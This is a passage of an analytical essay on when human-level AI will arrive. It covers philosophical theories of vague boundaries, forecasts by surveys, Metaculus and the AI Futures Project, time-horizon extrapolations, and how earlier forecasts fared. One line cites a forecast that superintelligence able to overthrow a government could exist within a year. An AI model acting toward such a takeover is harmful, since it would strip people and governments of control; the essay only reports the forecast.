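That range differs from a forecaster's uncertainty. In 2029, a forecaster might expect arrival between 2031 and 2050, and she could narrow that estimate as evidence came in. But a historian in 2060 with complete records of every model and test would still have to answer "between 2031 and 2036".

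Supervaluationists reject the small-upgrade premise because on each definition some version is the first to arrive. That version differs between definitions, so it isn't true of any particular upgrade that it brought arrival. Critics object that this is still a commitment to a sharp boundary, since "some single upgrade brought arrival" comes out true, and they ask how it can be true if it isn't true of any upgrade in particular. Supervaluationists answer that a term has a sharp boundary only if some specific upgrade is the boundary on every definition, and none is. Similarly, a woman who has promised a friend a bottle of wine owes him a bottle, but not any particular one.

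A harder problem is that "acceptable" is vague too, so the range from 2031 to 2036 has no exact ends, just as twilight has no exact beginning. Philosophers who want a complete theory of truth have more reason to worry about this than forecasters do, because "roughly 2031 to 2036" would be far more precise than most of what forecasters can offer. Fine has since moved to a different theory, in which vagueness concerns a term's relation to a whole range of cases instead of to any single one.

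### Partly true for a time

On a *degree theory*, statements can be partly true. "AI has arrived" might be true to degree 0 in 2030, 0.5 in 2033 and 1 in 2036. The theory fits how people talk about gradual change and explains why the small-upgrade premise is so tempting.

In one standard system, due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, "if P, then Q" is fully true when Q is at least as true as P. Otherwise it falls short of full truth by the difference between them. Suppose each of the 1,000 upgrades between versions 6,000 and 7,000 makes "this system has not arrived" less true by 0.001. Each step of the argument is then 0.999 true, so we readily accept it. But the small losses add up, and by version 7,000 the statement is completely false.

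A degree of truth of 0.5 differs from a 50% probability. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance that AI has arrived is still certain that it either has or hasn't. But if "AI has arrived" is half true in 2033, then in Łukasiewicz's system "AI either has or has not arrived" is also only half true.

Williamson objects to such degree-of-truth systems with an example of two identical heaps, from which someone removes matching grains. The same objection applies to two identical copies of an AI model that run in Dublin and Oslo and receive the same upgrades. When "the Dublin copy has arrived" is half true, so is "the Oslo copy has not arrived". The usual rule gives an "and" statement the degree of its less true part, so "the Dublin copy has arrived and the Oslo copy has not" is also half true. But the copies are identical, so that statement should be completely false.

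One reply is to change the rule. Dorothy Edgington proposed a theory in which the degree of a combined statement depends on how its parts are connected, much as its probability does. Given that the Dublin copy has arrived, the degree to which the Oslo copy has not is zero, so the combined statement also gets zero. This answers Williamson's objection but makes the theory less simple.

Degree theories of vagueness leave open where their numbers come from. A model that is excellent at law and poor at music may be neither closer to the boundary nor further from it than a model with the opposite strengths, but a single scale implies that one is ahead or that they are exactly level. Some degree theorists answer that the numbers are only a convenient model of vagueness, not measurements. Because AI abilities are so uneven, forecasters should treat a figure such as "80% of the way to AGI" with the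 same caution.

### A boundary that moves with the comparison

*Contextualists* think that the boundary of a vague word shifts with what the speaker is comparing. Diana Raffman imagines someone working through the whole series in order. At some version she switches from "not arrived" to "arrived". When she switches, she also becomes willing to reclassify the last few versions before it, so she never treats two neighbours differently at any one moment. The small-upgrade premise seems true because any two neighbours do belong in the same category when we look at them side by side. But the paradoxical conclusion requires one fixed standard for all 10,000 versions, and the premise is false on any fixed standard.

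Under contextualism, two different dates can also both be correct. A small firm that compares AI with the bookkeeper it could afford might say that AI arrived in 2031. A research hospital that compares it with leading specialists might say 2035, without contradicting the firm.

Critics reply that the paradox returns once we hold the context fixed. Even with the same list of tasks, the same experts and the same judges, some versions will still be unclear cases. The critics also say that Raffman explains how people behave as they go through a series, whereas the original puzzle is about the series itself, whether or not anybody looks at it. Contextualists answer that the two are hard to separate, because the puzzle depends on neighbouring versions being only slightly different, and what counts as "slightly" depends on how people judge. This is a reasonable defence of contextualism as an explanation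 of why the argument is persuasive, but it doesn't remove the unclear cases.

None of the four accounts gives forecasters an exact date, but they agree about the clear cases. Forecasters can therefore predict the last year in which AI clearly falls short and the first in which it clearly doesn't. They can also write a resolution criterion, but this replaces the original question with a more exact one, just as a legal age of eighteen replaces the question of when someone becomes an adult.

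### Versions that nobody can tell apart

The word "indistinguishable" adds another problem because looking the same height, unlike being the same height, is not *transitive*. Even if Ann looks as tall as Beth and Beth looks as tall as Carol, Ann may not look as tall as Carol, because two differences that are each too small to see can add up to a visible one.

Suppose that judges prefer each version of an AI system to the one before it in 51% of blind comparisons. To detect so small a difference, an experimenter would need about 20,000 judgments, so in any ordinary test neighbouring versions would be indistinguishable. On the common assumption that the odds multiply from one version to the next, judges would prefer a version to the one ten steps earlier about 60% of the time, which some 200 judgments would usually reveal. With 100 steps between them, they would prefer the later version 98%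 of the time:

(51/49)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55, and 55/56 ≈ 98%.

A company that compares each new model only with the last one could therefore report "no noticeable change" 100 times in a row while its models went from plainly worse than people to plainly as good. Comparing every model with the same human standard avoids this, but the date when AI appears to match people would still depend on the size of the test, since a small test can miss a real difference.

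The philosopher Michael Dummett thought that words are incoherent if they apply to anything indistinguishable from something they already apply to. If anything that looks just like a red patch must itself be red, then a long enough series of patches, each looking just like the one before, makes orange red. "Arrived" would have the same defect if it meant "indistinguishable from something that has arrived". Defining it as "no worse than an augmented human, within a stated margin" avoids this, because testers then compare every version with the augmented human instead of with the version before it.

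### A destination that gets harder to name

If the boundary is vague, people may have been able to ignore that for so long because it was far away. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the destination of someone driving to the Bay Area. The vagueness of "the Bay Area" matters little from far away, but more as the driver gets close. A driver leaving New York, nearly 3,000 miles away, can put off choosing between San Francisco and San Jose, which are only about 50 miles apart. When she is 60 miles away, her choice determines which road she takes.

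The choice of definition matters more when the forecast date is near. Suppose AI will meet one definition of matching humans three years before another. The difference is trivial to a forecaster who expects the earlier date in 50 years, but for one who expects it in two years, the later date is more than twice as far away.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes AGI in much the same way, as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When all AI was narrow, the term was a useful way to refer to something broader. The best systems now exceed some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so the term means different things to different people. If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met most of the definitions at about the same time. Because its abilities are so uneven, Toner expects long gaps between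 when it meets one definition and when it meets another. She would prefer that people name the specific change they have in mind, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips.

Uneven abilities also limit Irving's comparison. The Bay Area is small compared with the drive from New York, but AI may meet different definitions of AGI many years apart. In the earlier example with ten stubborn tasks, machines matched people at half of all tasks by 2028 and at the last one in 2057. Because those dates are 29 years apart, the forecaster's choice of definition mattered from the start.

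### Whether disagreement shows that arrival is near

A short online essay, *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It’s Near*, uses a similar travel story to argue about when AGI will arrive. Friends who live far from New York easily agree to go there, but as the trip approaches, they start arguing about whether they meant Brooklyn or Broadway, and which show. The essay concludes that AGI must be very close because people now argue about whether it already exists.

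In the discussion below the essay, a defender of the argument puts it in terms of Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the probability that AGI exists before we take the dispute into account. Let *V* be the probability of such a dispute if AGI does not exist, divided by its probability if AGI does. Then

P(AGI | dispute) = 1 / (1 + *V*(1 − *p*)/*p*).

If *p* is 20% and a dispute is ten times as likely with AGI as without it (*V* = 0.1), the probability rises to 71%. If a dispute is nearly as likely without AGI (*V* = 0.8), it rises only to 24%. The formula is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on *V*, and the defender gives no evidence that *V* is small.

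There are good reasons to doubt that arguments over whether AGI has arrived show that it is near. Companies can attract customers and investors by announcing AGI, and critics then respond, whatever the machines can do. More people also discuss AI now. In 2014 people argued over whether the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, although its conversation was poor.

A sceptic in the same discussion joked that people disagree about what the Second Coming will look like, so it must be upon us. The sceptic added that if someone defined AGI as AI that builds Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, other people's quarrels about AGI would be no reason to expect Dyson spheres soon. The reply was that a dispute is evidence about the average meaning of a word, not about any one person's. That seems right, and it makes the argument much weaker for the standard of matching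 tool-assisted humans at every task, which is far stricter than the average meaning of AGI. The dispute is some evidence that AI has met the loosest definitions, but little evidence of how long it will take to meet the strictest.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold and that AI's effects will depend on its slow spread through society rather than on sudden breakthroughs (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

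Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a clear milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and because it changed the world at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be open to doubt and its effects to be gradual. Businesses took decades to reorganise around electricity and computers, and they think AI will spread at a similar pace. They also distinguish what a system can do from what people allow it to do. If a society doesn't let AI run medical experiments on people, AI can't replace medical researchers, however capable it is. So a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give an employer or a government no particular reason to act that day.

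One reply is that a vague boundary can still separate very different conditions. Nobody can name the second at which night begins, but drivers need headlights at midnight and not at noon. A participant in *AGI is Here*, another online discussion, similarly argues that AGI remains a useful concept even though people will disagree about exactly where to draw its boundaries. The participant suggests the term "minimum viable AGI" for systems that people can reasonably call AGI, even if not everyone would.

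This reply refutes the claim that AGI can't matter because it has no sharp boundary, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument, which would apply even if the boundary were sharp. If AGI's arrival took five years and its effects another thirty, the exact year would matter little to most employers. The economic argument is weakest where AI can have large effects without first spreading through the economy, above all in AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-improving AI could produce sudden changes and that people should watch for them, but point out that AI might meet a definition of AGI well before or well after it could improve itself.

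Matching people at *every* cognitive task is even less likely than AGI to stand out as a milestone. Employers have a practical reason to notice when people no longer add anything to one kind of work, because they can then stop paying people to do it. By the time machines match people at the last of 1,000 tasks, this will already have happened for the other 999, and the last one may affect only a handful of specialists.

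## Forecasts of the date and what each counts as arrival

Published median dates for human-level AI run from 2027 to 2116. Few of these forecasts are about the same event, and hardly any specify whether AI has to match people who use AI.

The largest survey is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 AI researchers answered that October. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, regularly questions a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. The AI Futures Project, a small group that models how AI could automate AI research, revises its dates every few months, most recently on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

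Shane Legg has for more than a decade put a 50% chance on AGI by 2028, and he repeated that forecast in an interview in October 2023. By AGI he means a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of very fast progress by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, noted that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was one of three company heads who had predicted AGI within five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, debated Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower change, in November 2026, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises their forecasts.

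Ajeya Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that, for AI research, she roughly expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. Together, these intervals put supremacy in about 2031.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Target | Standard of comparison | Median, or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply | Human workers, tools unspecified | 2047 |
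| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Full automation of labour: the same for every occupation | Human workers, tools unspecified | 2116 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024, published September 2026 | HLMI | Human workers, tools unspecified | 2042 |
| FRI experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 90th-percentile professionals, tools unspecified | 2050, if before 2100 |
| FRI superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
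| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes four tests | Unaided people and fixed scores | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes four harder tests | Unaided people and fixed scores | October 2032 |
| Legg | October 2023 | AI does the cognitive tasks people typically can | Typical people, apparently unaided | 2028 |
| Hassabis | By April 2025 | AGI | Humans, tools unspecified | Within five years |
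| Cotra | 2026 | AI research would speed up if the humans left | Researchers who use AI | About 2031 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | The best researchers, without AI | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Top experts, tools unspecified | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Experts, tools unspecified | Over 50% before 2029 |
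| Erdil | November 2026 | Same | Same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Unspecified | 2040 |
| Naam, a sceptic | November 2026 | Long tasks in real workplaces | Working time of human staff | No date |

Some of these dates are conditional. AI Impacts asks researchers to assume that science continues undisrupted, and Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose. If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening in 2027 without a slowdown, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that year out, the overall chance is 35%. The no-slowdown condition matters in late 2026 because several leading companies have supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Indian Express.

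### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts used nearly the same questions in each wave. In the full definition of HLMI in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A date for HLMI is therefore a date by which somebody could build such machines, even if no employer adopted them.

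For full automation of labour, the survey asks about occupations instead of tasks. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", as quoted by VentureBeat. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the 69-year gap between the two forecasts is hard to justify.

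The survey's design explains part of the gap between the two dates. Each researcher received a random selection of the questions, so few had to reconcile the two. Those asked about occupations began by considering several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated, which probably made them think harder about difficult cases. People also read the wording differently. Sarma and colleagues, the RAND reviewers, describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the definition only requires that machines could do the work.

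Question framing shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years even when the target stays the same. AI Impacts asks some researchers for the year in which HLMI becomes 50% likely, and asks others how likely HLMI is by a given year. The second group's answers tend to imply later dates. Neither framing is obviously right, so the median for HLMI is uncertain by at least ten to fifteen years, even before accounting for doubts about the researchers' expertise.

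The published date also depends on calculations that the surveyed researchers never see. Each researcher gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 25% chance within 50 years. If the chance is the same in every year, the probability reaches 50% after about 120 years. If the yearly chance grows in proportion to the time that has passed, it reaches 50% after about 78 years. Two more answers from that person would narrow the choice of curve, but a date such as 2116 would still depend partly on the curve's shape.

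Averaging the forecasts of people who disagree is just as awkward. If one researcher is certain HLMI will come between 2030 and 2040, and another is certain it will come between 2080 and 2100, their average probability that it will have arrived is 50% for every year from 2040 to 2080. Any of those years could serve as the median, though both researchers think HLMI will not arrive then.

The median for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the next wave. Forecasters who use all their evidence should not be able to predict which way they will revise next, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that researchers were slow to react to new evidence. Three waves with different respondents are weak evidence of this. Still, the newest answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and the highest score on the Epoch index had risen by about 24 points since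 they were collected.

### Tests on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids some of these problems by listing exact tests. For the question on "weakly general AI", a single system has to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns;
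- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms of its first level, with less than 100 hours of play.

For the first "general AI system", the requirements are harder:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio;
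- assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware;
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a broad academic test, and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

In both cases, one integrated system must have all the abilities, so a chess engine and a chatbot packaged together would not count. This requirement pushes the date back. If each of four independent tests had an 84% chance of being passed by a given year, the chance of all four being passed by then would be only 50%.

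The tests make the question easy to judge, but they are outdated. Language models have probably already met the standards for academic questions, pronouns and programming, while the Loebner contest no longer runs, so somebody would have to stage a replacement. A forecaster may now spend as much effort guessing whether anyone will arrange the remaining tests as guessing what AI can do.

The harder question could also give the wrong date for arrival. It would resolve too late if a system surpassed every tool-assisted lawyer and mathematician before any robot could build the car. It could resolve too early because a system might pass all four tests and still be unable to run an office, and none of the tests requires it to match a person who uses AI.

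### A panel that votes

FRI's panel considers a much broader range of work, defining AGI as an AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The question resolves when most panellists agree that such a system exists.

Under this rule, the forecast depends on when panellists recognise the capability as well as when it appears. If they would need three years to agree, a median of 2050 for agreement would imply 2047 for the capability. An impressive demonstration might instead persuade them before the capability exists. Each panellist also has to predict what the others will think, much as Turing forecast what educated people would say about thinking machines.

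The median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If we treat the panel as one forecaster, the probability of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so it reaches 50% only after 2050.

### When AI takes over AI research

The AI Futures Project's first milestone, the *automated coder*, is narrower. It is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The *superhuman AI researcher* is the equivalent for research as a whole, reached when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

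Both are forms of parity in the notation used earlier for Cotra's milestones, because they compare the output of AI alone, *Y*(0, A), with the output of people alone, *Y*(H, 0). Neither involves *Y*(H, A), the output of people and AI together. A company could therefore prefer AI alone to the best researchers alone and still lose a lot of output by dismissing its researchers.

The project's broader target is *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is closer to matching tool-assisted humans at every cognitive task, but "virtually" allows some exceptions and the definition leaves open whether the experts may use AI.

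Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste, the skill of choosing good ideas and experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff say they get from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
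| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the project's full model and keep the runs that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |

The estimates agree closely, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of them use figures from Anthropic or METR's report about Anthropic. An error in those sources would shift these estimates together. The last method gives a later date if its runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026.

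METR's report changed the project's forecasts more than any other evidence. Lifland and colleagues take it to imply that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% in even the project's most aggressive forecast. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

A result this surprising is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement. The researchers are looking for what they got wrong. METR was very uncertain about the size of the acceleration, and outsiders cannot see its best evidence. A forecaster who had trusted the old model would reasonably move part of the way towards the new estimate, and how far depends on how much she trusts METR.

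Others who follow the evidence closely have revised their forecasts by different amounts. The blogger Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Patel, who interviewed him, expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

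Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the most alarming of these predictions come from a small circle of people who know one another well, and that even most of that circle expects the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. The forecasts also concern different milestones, since an AI could become able to overthrow a government while it was still worse than a tool-assisted editor at checking footnotes.

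### From a threshold to a date

Many forecasters turn a required level of ability into a date by extending a trend. With METR's time horizons, the calculation is:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon).

The logarithm is the number of times the horizon has to double. METR's latest usable figure for the horizon is 16 hours at a 50% success rate, for a model it tested in March 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, reaching that horizon would take about 14 months. The following table also covers longer tasks and a slower doubling time of seven months, which is close to the average since 2019.

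| Required horizon | Doublings | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 41 months (August 2029) | 72 months (March 2032) |

At either pace, requiring a work-year instead of a work-month doubles the wait, and requiring ten work-years triples it, which fits Cotra's remark that a change of definition can double or triple a short median. A mistake in the threshold has a limited effect, since a requirement ten times as long adds 13 months at the faster pace, but a mistake in the doubling time affects every doubling still to come.

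Kokotajlo has made both kinds of change. In April 2026, he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Together with new data, these changes moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

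The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, a work-month would take 12 months, a work-year 21 and ten work-years 26. The machine would reach a horizon of any length within 40 months:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) identifies two large weaknesses in the method. People disagree about this kind of acceleration, and nobody knows which horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does. An AI might manage most year-long projects and still fail at some short ones. The project therefore now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, though that depends on people's reports of their own productivity.

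The trend may also slow down, because developers have raised spending on computing very quickly and cannot keep doing so forever. The starting value is uncertain as well, since 16 hours was only a lower limit.

Time horizons also vary with the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 20 equals 17 months of progress and a factor of three about six months, so the choice of tasks can shift a forecast date by nearly two years.

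Starting from Naam's estimate for real work at OpenAI, about 16 minutes at 80% success, gives much later dates. Reaching a work-month would take 37 months at the faster pace and 65 at the slower one, and reaching a work-year would take 51 or 90 months. Naam would consider even these dates too early if OpenAI's figure keeps growing as slowly as it did from June to October.

More fundamentally, the horizon does not measure how much a person would improve the result. A machine with a horizon of ten work-years might finish half of all projects of that length, while a person working with it might finish 80%. Therefore, no value of the horizon counts as arrival by itself.

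### How earlier forecasts have fared

Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecasts of AGI have resolved yet, so nobody can use them to judge how reliable the forecasters are. A researcher who said 2047 can be proved wrong before then only if AGI arrives early. However, people can check shorter-range forecasts by the same forecasters.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts of AI progress over about 18 months, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

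Several of the misses were large. When Todd joined FRI's panel in August 2025, he was more optimistic than most, and expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

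The largest error in AI Impacts' survey was also about mathematics. In December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the solution, and doing so could take years, but by Todd's count AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd had given a 7% chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027.

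The same forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic output by now, which makes the record harder to interpret. They may have underestimated AI's progress on tests with answers a computer can check, while judging its progress on ordinary work about right. Redwood Research's much longer horizons for easily checked tasks fit this explanation. General pessimism about AI should have led the forecasters to underestimate its economic effects too.

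Todd has an interest in the outcome, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His scores on different benchmarks are also not independent, because most of them reflect the same fact, that AI continued on the faster trend that began in 2024 instead of returning to the older one. The 18 months are good evidence that forecasters reacted too slowly to that change, but they are little more than one test of the forecasters' judgment.

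AI 2027 predicted some measures well and others badly. The AI Futures Project first estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised its estimate to 70% to 90%. A critic on Second Thoughts objected that this figure came mostly from benchmarks and data centres, and that AI had given researchers only 17% of the speed-up the scenario predicted by then. The reply was that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

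The scenario's authors have explained that 2027, the year in its title, was the one they thought most likely when they published it, and that their medians were somewhat later. Their revisions since then have gone in both directions. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had, partly because it assumed less help from AI before that point. The 2026 updates reversed much of that change. A forecast that moves by several years within twelve months is a poor basis for plans that depend on a particular year, although it is a fair summary of the latest evidence.

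People with good access to the evidence were surprised too. According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected the acceleration they found at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Disagreement about the same event

Forecasters who share a definition of AGI still disagree about when it will arrive. The RAND reviewers group these disputes under three questions: whether present methods can reach AGI, how quickly AI will speed up its own improvement, and how fast it will spread through the economy. People who agree about every benchmark score to date can answer all three differently, because the scores measure only what AI has already done.

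Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts differ partly because they are for different events. Erdil's median for full automation, which includes physical work, is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. On the one event they both forecast, AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil gave about 20% and Kokotajlo over 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that either figure calls for urgent preparation.

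Their views for 2027 will be easier to compare. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI can do much more or much less than that, people will learn something about whose model is better long before 2040.

### The forecasts closest to the augmented human

Cotra's target, supremacy in AI research, is the only one that clearly compares AI alone with people who have AI. Her date may be slightly late for when AI matches those people in that field, because supremacy is a slightly stricter standard than matching them. It is probably too early for every cognitive task, since AI research is only one occupation. Her view has also changed since she gave the intervals. In November 2026, according to Mother Jones, Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

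The definition of top-expert-dominating AI covers nearly the right range of tasks. If the humans compared with the AI may not use AI themselves, the forecast date is too early for AI that matches tool-assisted humans. The definition also allows a few exceptions, which makes the date earlier still. FRI's definition covers a similar range of tasks and sets a lower human standard, but it requires a majority of the panel to agree, which could delay its date by years.

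Legg's target and the easier Metaculus question require much less than arrival, so their dates of 2028 are best read as lower bounds on the arrival date. The date for a superhuman AI researcher is also likely to be too early, because that AI only has to beat researchers working without AI, and only in a single field. Erdil's full automation and both of AI Impacts' targets could come before or after arrival, depending on whether it takes longer to develop the necessary robots or to replace the last human contributions to mental work.

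Turning any of these into a forecast of arrival requires an estimate of how long people remain useful after machines can beat unaided humans. Suppose AI first matches unaided experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 2028. If other cognitive work followed Cotra's guess for AI research, about a year from parity to supremacy, arrival would come in about 2029. If it followed correspondence chess, where people stayed useful for at least eleven years, arrival would come in 2039 or later. None of the forecasters in the table has published an estimate of this interval for cognitive work as a whole.

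## Why arrival may be recognised only afterwards

If one of these forecasts is right, people may not know it when the year comes. Sam Altman said in Scientific American that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on the month or year of AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also spoken of AGI as something people will recognise when they look back. On Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra says she thinks it will be hard to tell when AIs first become able to carry on AI research by themselves, however slowly, and that she "wouldn't be totally shocked" to learn that they already can.

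Altman's remark is about disagreement, though, which hindsight may not end. People can recognise arrival afterwards only if they later get evidence that nobody had at the time, such as more test results, the outcome of a trial that nobody had thought worth running, knowledge of what the machines led to, or figures on jobs and output. These would come at different times and might point to different dates.

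### Waiting for a change to outgrow the noise

If the record on the Epoch index speeds up from 8 points a year to 15, the gap between the new trend and the old one grows by 7 points a year. If ordinary variation between models hides any gap smaller than 3 points, analysts have to wait

3 / (15 − 8) ≈ 0.43 years,

or about five months, before they can see the change. Three points is a realistic figure. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, extends about three points on either side of its score. A larger change shows sooner. An increase from 15 points a year to 30 would take a little over two months to see, and an increase from 15 to 18 would take a year.

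A real acceleration of about this size happened in 2024, but analysts took much longer to establish it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to 8 April 2024, using scores up to December 2025. Of 149 models, the analysts kept the 17 that set a record when they came out. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, and chose the break date, from 5,000 candidates, that minimised the squared errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and by 15.5 after it.

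A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the analysts also checked whether the better fit justified the extra complexity. One standard measure favoured the bent line by about 13 to 1, and a stricter one favoured it by about 6 to 1. They then repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamplings of the data, and the bent line scored better in 90% of them on the first measure and about 80% on the second.

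The acceleration was therefore probably real, but its date is much less certain. Epoch could tell from twenty months of later data that the pace had changed and roughly by how much, but its 90% interval for the date still spans 17 months, from March 2023 to August 2024. One likely reason is that no model in these data beat GPT-4's March 2023 score for almost a year, so there were no new records to show when the trend changed.

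The delay was partly avoidable, because nobody had built the index in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly someone with such an index could detect an acceleration. The paper simulated model scores in which the pace of improvement doubled on a known date. Its method detected the change within two or three months if the noise was moderate and the acceleration affected all the models at once. With eight times as much noise, detection took about four times as long.

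But the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. Suppose real accelerations happen in one period out of five and the method catches all of them. The share of its alarms that are correct is then

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38) ≈ 40%.

Analysts who want fewer false alarms generally have to wait for more data. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper, adds that real accelerations may build more gradually than the simulated ones. A gradual acceleration has no single starting date.

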